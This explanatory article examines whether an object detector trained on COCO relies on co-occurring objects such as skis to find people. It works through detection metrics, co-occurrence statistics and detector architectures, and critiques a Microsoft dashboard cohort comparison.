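# Testing whether a person detector relies on the person or on other objects in the scene

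## What the question asks and what a detector reports

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label, such as "person" or "skis", and a confidence score. Engineers train it on photographs in which people have marked and named the objects. Training rewards correct labels and well-placed boxes, regardless of which pixels the detector used to produce them.

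Suppose a detector receives a photograph of a skier on a slope and returns a "person" box around her with a score of 0.93. The detector may have responded to features of her body, such as the head, jacket and bent knees. Or it may have inferred a person from the skis, because skis nearly always appeared with a person in its training photographs, and placed the box where a skier's body usually is. It may also have used both, for example with the body contributing most of the score and the skis the rest. We can't tell which happened from this photograph alone. We need photographs in which the person and skis appear separately, such as skis leaning against a wall or a person standing in the snow without any.

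Context is everything in the image outside the person's pixels. The skis are a co-occurring object, meaning an object of another class in the same image. *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection*, a 2024 paper, divides context into co-occurrence, relative location and scale. Skis provide at least the first two, because they appear with the person and lie under the feet. Images with skis also tend to contain snow, which is another kind of context.

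### Boxes, scores and the measures built on them

A detector gives each box a number called the confidence score. The user picks a threshold and discards the boxes that score below it. A score of 0.93 does not by itself mean that 93% of boxes with that score contain a person.

To decide whether a box is correct, evaluators compare it with the labelled box by intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where the two boxes overlap}}{\text{area that the two boxes cover together}}$$

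If a labelled person is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and a predicted box of the same size is 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes overlap on 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels and together cover 120 × 200 = 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The predicted box counts as correct under the usual requirement of at least 0.5, but as an error if the requirement is 0.7, even though it is clearly on the person.

In a hypothetical photograph of a ski slope with four labelled people, A to D, the detector returns five "person" boxes. Skier C has the shifted box just described.

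| Box | Confidence score | What lies under the box | Best IoU with a labelled person | Correct at IoU 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Skier A | 0.88 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.90 | Skier B | 0.76 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.70 | Skis planted upright in the snow | 0 | No |
| 4 | 0.60 | Skier C | 0.67 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.40 | Skier D's legs and skis | 0.35 | No |

Recall is the share of labelled people that the detector finds, here 3 of 4, or 0.75. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, here 3 of 5, or 0.6. Both depend on the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, box 5 drops out and precision rises to 0.75, with recall unchanged. At 0.8, only the first two boxes remain, so precision rises to 1.0 and recall falls to 0.5.

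Average precision (AP) sums up this trade-off for one class. *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018), a survey of the field, describes how evaluators vary the threshold, obtain a series of precision and recall pairs, and derive AP from the resulting curve; AP is the area under it. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) gives the recipe used with COCO, the dataset described below. At each of 101 recall levels from 0 to 1, the evaluator takes the highest precision that the detector reaches at that recall or beyond. In the example this is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, then zero, because no box ever finds skier D. The area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. The recipe then repeats the calculation at ten IoU requirements from 0.50 to 0.95 and averages the results, which brings the same five boxes down to about 0.43. (A real evaluation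 pools the boxes from thousands of images before it ranks them.)

AP is poorly suited to the question about skis. It counts both box 3 and box 5 as errors, but only box 3 is a false person, a "person" box where no person is present, while box 5 is a poorly placed box on a real person. AP also combines missed people and false persons in one score, so a detector that used skis to find more skiers, but also reported people wherever skis stood alone, could end with much the same AP as before. Recall and a count of false persons measure these two effects separately.

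### COCO and its everyday scenes

Much of the evidence on this question comes from models trained on COCO (Common Objects in Context), which Lin, Maire and colleagues introduced in *Microsoft COCO* (2014). *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for detectors, still counts COCO among the most reputable datasets for the task. COCO has 328,000 images and 91 object categories, 80 of which are covered in the 2014 release.

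Lin and colleagues wanted COCO to show objects as they appear in ordinary life, half hidden and surrounded by other things. A web search for "dog" tends to return one large dog in the middle of the frame, so they searched the photo site Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car". The results usually contained many other categories as well. An average COCO image has 7.7 labelled objects from 3.5 categories, and only 10% of the images have a single category, against more than 60% in the earlier datasets ImageNet and PASCAL VOC. Lin and colleagues argued that some objects are so small or ambiguous that only context can identify them, and they hoped to encourage research on using context this way.

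The drawback is that COCO also reflects what people choose to photograph, and people seldom photograph skis with nobody on them. The counts below, for 82,783 training images, come from Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, a replication of earlier work on context. The wine glass is included for contrast.

| Object | Images with a person | Images without a person | Share with a person |
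|---|---|---|---|
| Skis | 2,180 | 29 | 98.7% |
| Skateboard | 2,473 | 38 | 98.5% |
| Tennis racket | 2,336 | 24 | 99.0% |
| Snowboard | 1,146 | 22 | 98.1% |
| Baseball glove | 1,834 | 19 | 99.0% |
| Wine glass | 1,151 | 583 | 66.4% |

(The original study printed 2,209 as the number of ski images with a person. That is the total with and without; Kim and colleagues confirmed the slip with its authors.)

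The pattern in the table does not hold in reverse, since most photographs of people contain no skis even though nearly all photographs of skis contain a person. The published totals give a rough upper bound on the share of photographs of people that contain skis. The 2014 training and validation images contain nearly 270,000 outlined people, and annotators outlined at most about 15 objects of one category per image, so people must appear in at least some 18,000 images. Skis and a person appear together in 3,164 images, which is at most about 18% of the images with people. The true share is surely much lower, because few photographs contain 15 people.

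### Two directions

A detector could use objects to find people, so that skis raise the score of a "person" box. It could also use people to find objects, so that a person raises the score of a "skis" box. Evidence that a detector does one does not show that it does the other.

Most published measurements concern people used to find objects. A model in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021), for instance, was far less accurate on tennis rackets when no person was in the image. The study that Kim and colleagues replicated, by Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, worked with classifiers, models that name what an image contains without drawing boxes. It measured the bias of a category *b* towards a companion *z* as a ratio:

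$$\mathrm{bias}(b,z) = \frac{\text{average predicted probability of } b \text{ in images with } b \text{ and } z}{\text{average predicted probability of } b \text{ in images with } b \text{ but not } z}$$

For skis and people the ratio was 2.28, meaning that the classifier gave "skis" more than twice the average probability when a person was also present. Singh and colleagues point out that this measures how much "person" biases the prediction of "ski", not the reverse. "Person" is the companion category in nine of the 20 most biased pairs they list for COCO, and it is never the biased category.

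The pair "person, because of skis" almost certainly never qualified for the comparison. A pair could enter the list only if the companion appeared in at least 20% of the category's images, and by the bound above, skis appear in less than 20% of the images of people. The pair's absence from the list is therefore not evidence for or against the problem in the person class.

In *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors*, Cao and Johnson (2021) provide evidence closer to the person class. They adjusted the pixels of an artificial image until RetinaNet, a detector trained on COCO, gave a high "person" score at one fixed position. They did not optimize for any other object. They made 1,000 such images for each category, ran the detector on them and counted the other objects it reported with a score above 0.5. Surfboards appeared near most of the people, typically below them. The pattern was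 not always symmetric, since people appeared near more than 20% of beds but beds rarely appeared near people.

Cao and Johnson think detectors probably use such accompanying objects to recognise an object. Their result makes that plausible for people and surfboards, but it doesn't measure how much a detector's score for a real surfer in a real photograph would drop if the surfboard were removed. A detector might well reproduce a familiar combination without needing that combination to detect the person.

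Nemes and Jordan first asked the question in its present form in *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories* (2018). They examined how far detectors rely on an object's own pixels and how far they infer the object from the pixels of co-occurring categories. Chairs and tables appear together in both photographs and sentences, and they wanted to know whether such statistics could be transferred between image and text systems. They greyed out one category at a time, measured detection again, and found large losses for only some categories. Their opening example hides the skiers to test whether the detector uses people to find skis, and none of the results they tabulate has "person" as the target.

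In 2023 Microsoft asked nearly the same question about the person class in a walk-through of its responsible AI dashboard, a tool for inspecting a model's errors. It compared people pictured with skis or skateboards to people pictured with bats or tennis rackets. Later in the walk-through, it asked whether a detector would still find a pair of skis on a wall with no person there. That question runs in the opposite direction again, and a reader who misses the switch may mistake an answer about skis for one about people.

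### Three claims in one question

Even with the direction fixed, "does the detector rely on skis to find people?" runs together three claims that call for different evidence.

Context helps the detector find people who are hard to see. A distant skier may be a dark smudge twenty pixels high, and two thin parallel lines beneath the smudge are a fair reason to call it a person. People use context too, and Singh and colleagues note that it matters most when the visual signal is ambiguous or incomplete. *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection* (2017) examined how much context could improve detection scores at best. Simple co-occurrence could often bring large gains, but in some cases no significant improvement was possible, and the context tested could not correct badly placed boxes. In the worked example, skis might raise a faint skier's score above the threshold,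 but they would not correct the placement of box 5.

If this claim is true, the detector should have higher recall on small, blurred or half-hidden people when skis are in view than when they are not, with the people otherwise alike. The advantage should shrink for people who are large and clear. Cao and Johnson saw a similar pattern in their artificial images, where small objects had plenty of context and large ones had little, although their examples there were dogs and cars.

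Another claim is that an object on its own, such as skis, makes the detector report a person who isn't there. Singh and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a model sees a microwave in a kitchen and hallucinates the refrigerator that usually stands nearby. Testing the claim requires photographs of skis with no person in them, and a count of the "person" boxes that the detector returns. It also requires similar snow scenes with neither skis nor people, because detectors mistake all sorts of things for people and would report some false persons even without skis. COCO is poorly suited to this test because its 2014 validation set has only nine images with skis and no person, so a single false person changes the rate by 11 percentage points.

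The remaining claim is that the detector misses people who appear without the usual objects. A difference in detection rates can't establish this on its own, because it could also mean that the objects help. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 people with skis and 80 of 100 people without. The skis may have let it find ten people whom no detector could have recognised from the body alone. Or the detector may have relied on skis during training, learned to recognise bodies less well than it could have, and missed ten people it should have found.

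If the people the detector missed are tiny or partly hidden, the skis were probably helping it find people who are hard to see. If they are in full view and good light, the detector has come to depend on skis when it should not need them. A stronger check would be to train a second detector on photographs in which skis and people appear together no more often than chance, and see whether it finds more of the people without skis.

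For COCO's person class, this last claim seems the least likely of the three, at least for skis. Most of the people in the training images have no skis, so a detector that needed skis to detect people would have done badly throughout its training. This argument rests on the counts, and none of the studies above measured it. It is also weak evidence about whether skis lead the detector to report a person who isn't there, since only 29 of the training images could have taught it that skis sometimes appear without a person.

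## How other objects could affect a person's score

Skis can raise a "person" score only if information from their pixels reaches the calculation of that score. Every common detector design allows this, and most allow it by more than one route. Whether a network learns to use a route depends on training, and COCO's counts roughly indicate how much a detector could gain by using one.

### Routes from the skis to the score

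Many detectors begin with a stack of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer computes each cell of its output from a small patch of its input, commonly 3 × 3 cells. One such layer connects an output cell to 3 × 3 pixels of the photograph. A second layer on top connects it to 5 × 5, because the cells at the edge of its patch have patches of their own. The part of the photograph that can affect a cell is the cell's receptive field. Networks also shrink the grid as they go deeper, so that neighbouring cells stand for points further apart in the photograph. If layer *l* has a filter *k* cells wide, and neighbouring cells of its input lie *j* pixels apart, the receptive field after all the layers has a width of

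$$r = 1 + \sum_l (k_l - 1)\, j_l$$

After the network halves the grid five times, *j* is 32 and a single 3 × 3 layer adds 64 pixels. In the original ResNet-50, a popular network for this part of a detector, the sum comes to 483 pixels. In a photograph 640 pixels wide, the field of a cell over a skier's chest could easily include her skis.

Pixels near the center of a receptive field can affect the output more than pixels near its edge. With two 3 × 3 layers, the central pixel has nine paths to the output cell and each corner pixel has one, and this difference grows as layers are added. Skis under someone's feet can therefore affect the "person" score much more than skis at the other end of the photograph.

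Other objects can affect a person's score in Faster R-CNN, a widely used two-stage detector, even though it scores each candidate region separately. Its convolutional layers first process the whole image into a grid of features, and a small network proposes rectangles that might hold an object. For each rectangle, the detector pools the features inside it into a small grid of fixed size and computes the class scores from that grid. Each feature inside the rectangle already carries information from its receptive field, including pixels outside the rectangle. A rectangle around a skier also tends to include part of her skis, which can then contribute to the score even without a wide receptive field.

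Pato, Negrinho and Aguiar (2019), in *Seeing without Looking*, describe such detectors as lacking context because they classify each proposal independently of the others. A confident "skis" box therefore does not affect the "person" box beside it, although the ski pixels may. To let detections affect one another, Pato and colleagues trained a second model that received only the class, score and position of every box in an image and returned new scores. It raised AP on COCO by 0.5 to 1 point out of 100 for Faster R-CNN and a related detector, Cascade R-CNN. The original detectors had evidently left some of this information unused, though part of the gain came from lowering the scores of duplicate boxes, and the figure covers all 80 classes together. In a product with this kind of rescoring step, a "skis" box could change a "person" score directly.

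Detectors in the DETR family (short for "detection transformer") replace the rectangles with object queries, vectors that the network refines over several layers until each yields a box and a score. In each layer a query takes in a weighted average of features from across the image:

$$\text{update to query } i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

Here *v* is the feature vector at location *j*, and the network computes the weight *w* from the query and that feature vector. This operation, called attention, is not limited by distance, so a query that ends up as a "person" box can give weight to skis anywhere in the photograph. In the original DETR design, the queries also attend to one another, which helps prevent duplicate detections of the same object. The same step can pass information from a query that already represents the skis to one whose "person" prediction is still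 uncertain.

Some recent models add a signal for the image as a whole. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, present a model from Meta that finds every instance of whatever a short phrase names, such as "striped cat". Its detector follows the DETR pattern, with one addition called the presence token. This is a learned vector whose only job is to estimate whether the named thing appears anywhere in the image. Each query then estimates whether it matches the thing, given that the thing is present, and the model multiplies the two:

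$$\text{score}_i = p(\text{present in image}) \times p(\text{query } i \text{ matches} \mid \text{present})$$

Carion and colleagues separated recognising an object from locating it because recognition benefits from cues across the whole image, while locating is a local task. For the prompt "person", skis could therefore affect the scores of every box at once through the presence token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coat on a ski rack gets a match score of 0.9. With a presence score of 0.2, the final score is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and a threshold of 0.5 removes the box. If the skis and snow raise the presence score to 0.6, the final score becomes 0.54 and the coat is wrongly detected as a person. The training data work against this to some extent because they include many hard negatives, which are phrases for things that are plausible in an image but absent from it. A tester who can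 read the presence score separately can tell whether a change in the final score came from the image as a whole or from the particular box.

Even though these routes exist, a detector may not use skis to find people. Training sets the weights along every route and could leave the contribution of the skis close to zero.

### What training rewards

Using skis as a cue can help a detector if skis change the odds that a person is present. Their effect on the odds can be calculated from three counts. Kim and colleagues' counts for training and test images add up to 3,164 images with both skis and a person and 38 with skis but no person. Dataset Ninja, an online catalogue of datasets, lists 66,808 images with people. That count is for the 2017 release of COCO, but Voxel51's documentation page *coco 2017* confirms that the 2014 and 2017 releases use the same images and divide them differently. Both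 releases have 123,287 labelled images. The count of images with people also agrees with *CrowdHuman* (2018), a benchmark for detecting people in crowds, which lists 64,115 COCO training images with people. That is 54% of the training images, and the remaining 2,693 are 54% of the 5,000 validation images.

| | Person | No person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skis | 3,164 | 38 | 3,202 |
| No skis | 63,644 | 56,441 | 120,085 |
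| Total | 66,808 | 56,479 | 123,287 |

Skis appear in 4.7% of the images with people, far below the rough upper bound of 18% worked out earlier.

Before anything else is known about a COCO image, the odds that it contains a person are 66,808 to 56,479, or 1.18 to 1. Learning that it contains skis multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common skis are in images with people than in images without:

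$$\frac{P(\text{skis} \mid \text{person})}{P(\text{skis} \mid \text{no person})} = \frac{3{,}164 / 66{,}808}{38 / 56{,}479} \approx 70$$

The odds of a person rise by a factor of 70, to 83 to 1, and the probability rises from 54% to 98.8%. This factor depends heavily on the 38 images that show skis but no person. It would be roughly 50 with a dozen more such images and roughly 100 with a dozen fewer, so it would be large either way.

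Learning that an image contains no skis does almost nothing:

$$\frac{P(\text{no skis} \mid \text{person})}{P(\text{no skis} \mid \text{no person})} = \frac{63{,}644 / 66{,}808}{56{,}441 / 56{,}479} \approx 0.95$$

If an image has no skis, the probability that it contains a person falls only slightly, from 54% to 53%, because most images have no skis whether or not they have people.

The same table shows the opposite pattern for a ski detector. A person in the image multiplies the odds of skis by only 1.9, because people appear in more than half of all images, but the absence of people divides those odds by about 40. A ski detector that has learned these odds will therefore tend to miss skis with nobody near them. For tennis rackets, the absence of people divides the odds by about 49, which is consistent with an earlier study that found poor accuracy on rackets without people.

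A detector might respond to many objects at once, and the absence of all of them could matter more than the absence of skis alone, but the effect is still small. The table below lists skis and seven other objects, including handbags and sports balls. Even if no two of these eight objects ever appeared in the same photograph of a person, the absence of all eight would reduce the odds of a person by no more than about 40%.

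### Where the gain is largest

How much a detector gains from skis also depends on how clearly it can recognise the body. Suppose for simplicity that the evidence from the body and the evidence from the skis are independent. Then their effects on the odds multiply, or add up on a log scale:

$$\log \text{odds}(\text{person} \mid \text{body, skis}) = \log \text{odds}(\text{person} \mid \text{body}) + \log 70$$

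A detector might give a faint skier on a distant slope a probability of 0.20 from the body alone. The factor for skis would raise this to 0.95. A common training penalty for a real person is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the detector gives, so the penalty would drop from 1.61 to 0.06. A skier in full view might get 0.99 from her body alone. The skis would raise this to 0.9999 but lower the penalty by only 0.01. Training therefore pushes the detector strongly to count skis as evidence when a person is faint, and hardly at all when the person is clear.

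Assuming independence overstates the gain, because skis usually appear with snow and add less evidence if the detector already responds to snow. The image-level factor of 70 includes whatever the snow, lift pylons and bright jackets contribute.

With that reservation, the counts suggest where to look for shortcuts in a detector trained on COCO. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training images but fails once the usual combination of objects is broken. If the detector has learned to use skis this way, it should falsely report people beside unattended skis. Training does little to discourage this, because a detector that reported a person in every COCO image with skis would be wrong in only 1.2% of them. Skis should also help the detector find people who are barely visible. Street and office scenes are much less promising, since the absence of skis there should barely lower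 a person's score.

### Image-level odds do not place a box

All of this concerns whether an image contains a person, whereas a detector must also locate the person. This difference affects how strongly one should expect false detections of people.

In a photograph with one skier, a detector may score thousands of candidate boxes, and nearly all of them should get a low "person" score. If the presence of skis raised the "person" score everywhere, the penalty would fall for the few boxes on the skier and rise for all the others. The cue is therefore useful only if it is tied to a position, such as a tall narrow box with two parallel skis at its lower edge. Cao and Johnson found surfboards below the people in their artificial images, which is at least consistent with such a cue. A detector that uses this cue is most likely to report a false person directly above skis that lie flat and side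 by side, as they would under someone's feet. It may report none near skis leaning against a wall or tied to a car roof, so a test that used only such skis could miss the problem.

The table of counts also misses some training examples of skis without a person, because it counts whole images. A photograph of a mountain café with twenty skiers and a long rack of skis counts as "skis and a person", but each pair on the rack is an example of skis with nobody on them. The loss penalises a "person" box there just as it would in an empty scene. The 3,164 shared images could contain hundreds of such examples or only a few, and image-level counts don't show which. So the odds of 83 to 1 probably exaggerate how strongly training pushes a detector to report a person above every pair of skis.

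A presence token is the exception. It makes an estimate for the whole image, so image-level odds apply to it directly. The exact figures would differ for SAM 3, which was trained on a much larger dataset than COCO. Even in SAM 3, a query has to supply a box.

### Choosing which objects to test

The same calculation works for any object with known counts. The table below uses the training and test images together.

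| Object | Images with a person | Images without | Odds of a person when object is present | Odds when object is absent | NPMI with "person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis racket | 3,516 | 34 | × 87 | × 0.95 | 0.170 |
| Baseball glove | 2,654 | 28 | × 80 | × 0.96 | 0.157 |
| Skis | 3,164 | 38 | × 70 | × 0.95 | 0.164 |
| Skateboard | 3,541 | 62 | × 48 | × 0.95 | 0.168 |
| Snowboard | 1,668 | 33 | × 43 | × 0.98 | 0.138 |
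| Sports ball | 3,876 | 160 | × 20 | × 0.94 | 0.165 |
| Handbag | 6,415 | 620 | × 8.7 | × 0.91 | 0.176 |
| Wine glass | 1,699 | 887 | × 1.6 | × 0.99 | 0.045 |

The last column is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), a standard measure of how far two things go together. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, use it to rate how well an object suits a background. For an object *a* and a person *b* it is

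$$\mathrm{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\log_2 \dfrac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}}{-\log_2 P(a,b)}$$

where *P*(*a*,*b*) is the share of all images that contain both. The value is 1 if the two only ever appear together, 0 if they are independent, and −1 if they never meet. Zlotnikov and colleagues report 0.87 for pizza in a pizzeria and −0.18 for pizza in a Zen garden.

For skis and people, *P*(*a*,*b*) is 0.0257, which is 1.82 times what independence would give. The logarithm of 1.82 is 0.87, and dividing by 5.28 gives 0.164. People are in 54% of all images, so no object can appear with them more than 1.85 times as often as chance. This is why the score looks low even though skis appear with a person 98.8% of the time. Among objects close to that limit, the order depends mostly on the denominator, which favours common pairs. Handbags score highest, although a handbag raises the odds of a person by a factor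 of 8.7, compared with 87 for a tennis racket.

NPMI is useful for screening a long list of objects, and it would correctly rank wine glasses near the bottom. But it is a poor guide to which object is most likely to cause a false "person" detection, and the likelihood ratio is better for that. NPMI is also symmetric, so it gives the same value for skis and people whether the concern is how skis affect the "person" score or how people affect the "skis" score.

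Anyone with labelled training images can compute either measure before running the detector. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that counts how often each pair of object classes appears together in a dataset, because detectors are known to exploit co-occurrence. The tool also checks scenes, and it showed that baseball gloves in COCO seldom appear outside sports fields. The factor of 80 for gloves may therefore be partly due to the grass and the fence, which a list of candidates drawn only from object classes would omit.

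### The biased pairs in COCO

Singh and colleagues ranked pairs by the bias ratio introduced earlier, which depends on a trained classifier's output, not just on the counts. They trained the classifier on 80% of the training images and computed the ratios on the other 20%. For each category, they kept the companion with the highest ratio, then selected the 20 categories where that ratio was largest.

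Some of the ratios are based on very few images. Without people, a fifth of the training set would hold about six images of skis and about four of baseball gloves. The ratio for gloves fell from 339 in the original study to 31 when Kim and colleagues repeated it, and the ratio for tennis rackets fell from 4.15 to 1.26. The ratio for skis barely changed, from 2.28 to 2.21. In the replication, however, snow biased skis the most, with a ratio of 2.22, slightly more than people did, so it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from the people themselves.

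In the best-known result, the classifier's AP, averaged over the 20 categories, was 66.2 out of 100 on test images where the category appeared with its companion and 24.5 where it appeared alone. The replication found 65.0 and 23.9. The gap is real, but it overstates the bias because the two test sets contain different numbers of correct answers. For skis, the first set has 984 images with skis and the second has nine, and both include the same 39,511 images without skis. An unbiased classifier that picked out two-thirds of the ski images in either set and wrongly picked 40 of the images without skis would have a precision of 94% (656 out of 696) on the first set and 13% (6 out of 46) on the second. The ratios of average probability avoid this problem because they use only images that contain the category.

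Classifiers may also be more prone than detectors to relying on other objects in the scene. Singh and colleagues point out that contextual bias is worse when the training labels name the objects but do not locate them. A detector learns from boxes, which at least tie the label "person" to a particular region.

Skis, like every other object in COCO, appear in too few photographs of people to have entered this list as a companion that biases "person". Chairs are the most common objects in the dataset after people, and according to Dataset Ninja they appear in 13,354 images. Even if all of those images included a person, chairs would appear in only 19.99% of the 66,808 images of people, below the 20% that Singh and colleagues required. Only backgrounds such as walls or sky, which the study also labelled, were common enough to pass.

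## A published cohort comparison and what it can show

Microsoft's 2023 dashboard walk-through is one of the few published examples that start from the person class. It compares two cohorts (groups of test images that share a stated property) from COCO. The first cohort had people with skis or skateboards, and the second had people with baseball bats or tennis rackets.

For each cohort, the dashboard calculates AP and average recall for the "person" class at an IoU threshold that the user sets. Raising the threshold usually lowers both numbers. In the first cohort, neither number fell when Microsoft raised it from 70% to 80%, and Microsoft concluded that the detector finds people there "with better fidelity" than in the cohort with bats and rackets. That may be true of these images, but it does not show whether the detector relies on the skis.

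### Both groups contain an object

Every image in both cohorts shows a person with sports equipment, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the detector finds people when there is no equipment. The table below gives invented recall figures for a detector that ignores equipment and one that depends on it heavily.

| | Skiers with skis | Players with rackets | Same skiers, no skis | Same players, no rackets |
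|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that ignores equipment | 90% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
| Detector that relies on equipment | 90% | 85% | 60% | 55% |

Microsoft's comparison covers only the first two columns, where the detectors are identical. The five-point difference between skiers and tennis players could come from posture, distance or anything else that differs between the two sports.

The problem is worse because skis and tennis rackets are both strong cues for a person in COCO. If a detector had learned to rely on such cues, one would be available in both cohorts, so most of the effect of that reliance would cancel out in the comparison.

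The dashboard also displayed results for all the test images together. These results are the closest thing to a baseline in the example, but they mix both cohorts with every other image, and Microsoft drew no conclusion about skis from them. A group of people without sports equipment would have been easy to form. The test set had 44 images, and a random draw of 44 from COCO would contain about 24 with people, few of them with skis, boards, bats or rackets.

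The cohorts might also differ because of brightness. In the same walk-through, Microsoft divided the images by mean pixel value, which normally runs from 0 for black to 255 for white. AP for people was lower in images with a mean above 151.31, and when the images were split into five groups, the drop appeared in those above 171.18. Ski slopes are mostly white, so photographs of skiers are probably brighter than photographs of tennis players. If the detector does worse on bright images, the ski cohort would score lower for a reason unrelated to skis. But splitting 44 images into five groups leaves an average of about nine in each, so the brightness result is also uncertain.

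### What a stricter IoU measures

Raising the IoU requirement from 70% to 80% changes the verdict only on boxes whose IoU lies between those values. For a labelled person 100 pixels wide, a predicted box of the same size that sits *d* pixels too far to one side has

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{100 - d}{100 + d}$$

This equals 80% at a shift of about 11 pixels and 70% at about 18, so a box that is 15 pixels off passes a 70% threshold but fails an 80% one. Under MathWorks' definitions for evaluating detectors, raising the threshold from 70% to 80% turns that box into a false positive, even though the detector's output is the same. The person under it also becomes a missed object if no other box matches.

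The confidence scores are also the same at both settings. If skis raised a skier's score from 0.4 to 0.9, the score would be 0.9 whether the evaluator required 70% or 80% overlap. That boost could affect AP at either setting, but the change in AP between the settings comes only from how well the boxes fit.

Tight boxes are slight evidence that the detector didn't estimate the body's position from the two skis alone, because it would be hard to place the sides of the box within 11 pixels that way. A close fit suggests that the detector used the body's outline to place the box, but it could still have relied on the skis to classify that outline as a person.

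A flat result is also weak evidence of how many people the detector finds. Suppose it finds five of ten skiers, each with an IoU of 0.9, and nine of ten tennis players, one of them with an IoU of 0.75. Recall for the skiers is flat at 50% across both settings, while recall for the players falls from 90% to 80% but is still much higher.

### Which images and how many

The first cohort's description changes several times, so it is hard to tell which images the result applies to. Skis, skateboards, surfboards and snowboards are four separate classes in COCO.

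| Step in the walk-through | Equipment pictured with the people | Count in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the cohort | Skis or skateboards | None |
| Reporting AP and average recall | Skis and surfboards | None |
| Selecting images by hand | Skis or snowboards, saved under the name "People on Skis or Surfboards" | 6 successful predictions |
| Viewing images by class | Skis or a surfboard | 3 images, all successes |
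| Viewing images by class | Skateboard | 1 image, an error |

The counts of six and three may both be right. Three snowboard images would explain the gap, or the six could be detected objects within three images. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference. The skateboard image also matters because the original definition would include it and the later ones would exclude it.

Even the most favourable count is too small to establish much. If the detector succeeded on six images out of six, the observed success rate is 100%, but a much less reliable detector could have had the same luck. The exact 95% interval shows how much less reliable. Its lower limit is the true success rate *p* at which six successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

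$$p^6 = 0.025, \qquad p = 0.025^{1/6} \approx 0.54$$

The interval therefore runs from about 54% to 100%. The other ways of counting give wider ones.

| Images counted | Successes | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| Six, from the manual selection | 6 of 6 | 54% to 100% |
| Three, from the class view | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| Those three and the skateboard image | 3 of 4 | 19% to 99% |

A tester would need 36 successes with no failures to raise the lower limit to 90%, and 72 to raise it to 95%. These figures hold only if the images are a random sample of the photographs that matter, and Microsoft doesn't say how it chose the 44.

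Comparing two small groups is even harder. Suppose the cohort with bats and rackets also had six images, and the detector succeeded on four of them, compared with all six in the other cohort. That difference could easily be due to chance. If two failures fell at random among twelve images, both would be in the same group 45% of the time.

The flat AP could easily be due to chance as well. If one in ten correct "person" boxes has an IoU between 0.7 and 0.8, a group with six correct boxes will have none in that range 53% of the time, and neither AP nor average recall would fall.

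### An error in which the detector found the person

In the skateboard image, the detector correctly found the person and the skateboard. It also reported a bench, and the image has no labelled bench, so the dashboard marked the whole image as an error.

This follows from how the dashboard defines an error. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI image dashboard in Azure Machine Learning studio (preview)*, an object detection image counts as incorrect if the detector gives an object the wrong label, reports a class that has no labelled object in the image, or misses a class that has one. The reported bench meets the second condition whether or not the image contains a bench. The walk-through doesn't establish whether COCO's annotators overlooked a real bench or the detector mistook something else, such as a ledge, for one.

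The detector found the person in this image, and AP for "person" ignores "bench" boxes, so the image is a success for the person class. Anyone who compared skateboarders to skiers by counting the dashboard's errors would have wrongly recorded a missed person here.

The same marking can be too lenient. In the view that sorts images by class, Microsoft describes an error as a mismatch between the predicted and true sets of class labels. Taken literally, this means an image with ten labelled people would pass even if the detector found only one, because "person" appears in both sets. So the interval of 54% to 100% describes how often the detector gets an image's list of classes right, and the detector's recall for people could be higher or lower.

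The successes also fall under a different IoU requirement from the AP result. According to Microsoft's documentation, the part of the dashboard that sorts images into successes and errors used a default of 50%, which users could not change there. So the six successes at 50% can't support a claim about what happens between 70% and 80%.

### What the example is useful for

The example demonstrates the tool well. A user can form a group of images, compare its scores with those of other groups, and then open a single image to see what went wrong. These steps revealed the bench, which a table of averages would not have shown.

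The walk-through includes a photograph of skis on a wall with no people in it, the kind of image needed to test for false person detections. The detector's top detection was a surfboard, and Microsoft recommends adding training images that show skis alone. Microsoft doesn't state in the text whether the detector also returned a "person" box, which is the result that would be useful for the person class. The example's only other evidence on people is a few saliency maps, which mark the pixels that affected a detection.

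A proper test could keep Microsoft's question but compare images of people with equipment, people without equipment, and equipment without people. The results could also include the number of images in each group.

### What the dashboard offers now

Microsoft's pages conflict on whether the Azure dashboard still handles images. The main documentation page, as of December 2025, lists support only for regression and classification models trained on tabular data, and refers readers to the open-source Responsible AI Toolbox for image and text dashboards. A September 2025 product page, *Responsible AI with Azure*, still advertises the dashboard for tabular, image and text models. The documentation is newer and more specific, so anyone repeating the example should probably use the toolbox.

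The image dashboard was still a public preview in July 2024, when Microsoft's *Use the responsible AI image dashboard (preview)* advised against using it for production work. The toolbox may not be changing much. In September 2025, the *responsibleai* page on piwheels, a third-party package index, listed version 0.36.0, from 8 July 2024, as the newest release of the toolbox's core Python package. That page doesn't cover the separate package for images.

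The preview let users build cohorts by filtering or by selecting images by hand. Filters could use metadata, which are extra columns about each image, so a tester could record whether skis and people are present, and how large the people are, before loading the images. Planning ahead matters because Microsoft's *Generate Responsible AI vision insights with YAML and Python (preview)* states that users could not make a new cohort from part of an existing one or add images to a cohort later. The tool also accepted the same dataset for training and testing, which a tester should avoid because a detector may find people in its training images but miss similar people elsewhere.

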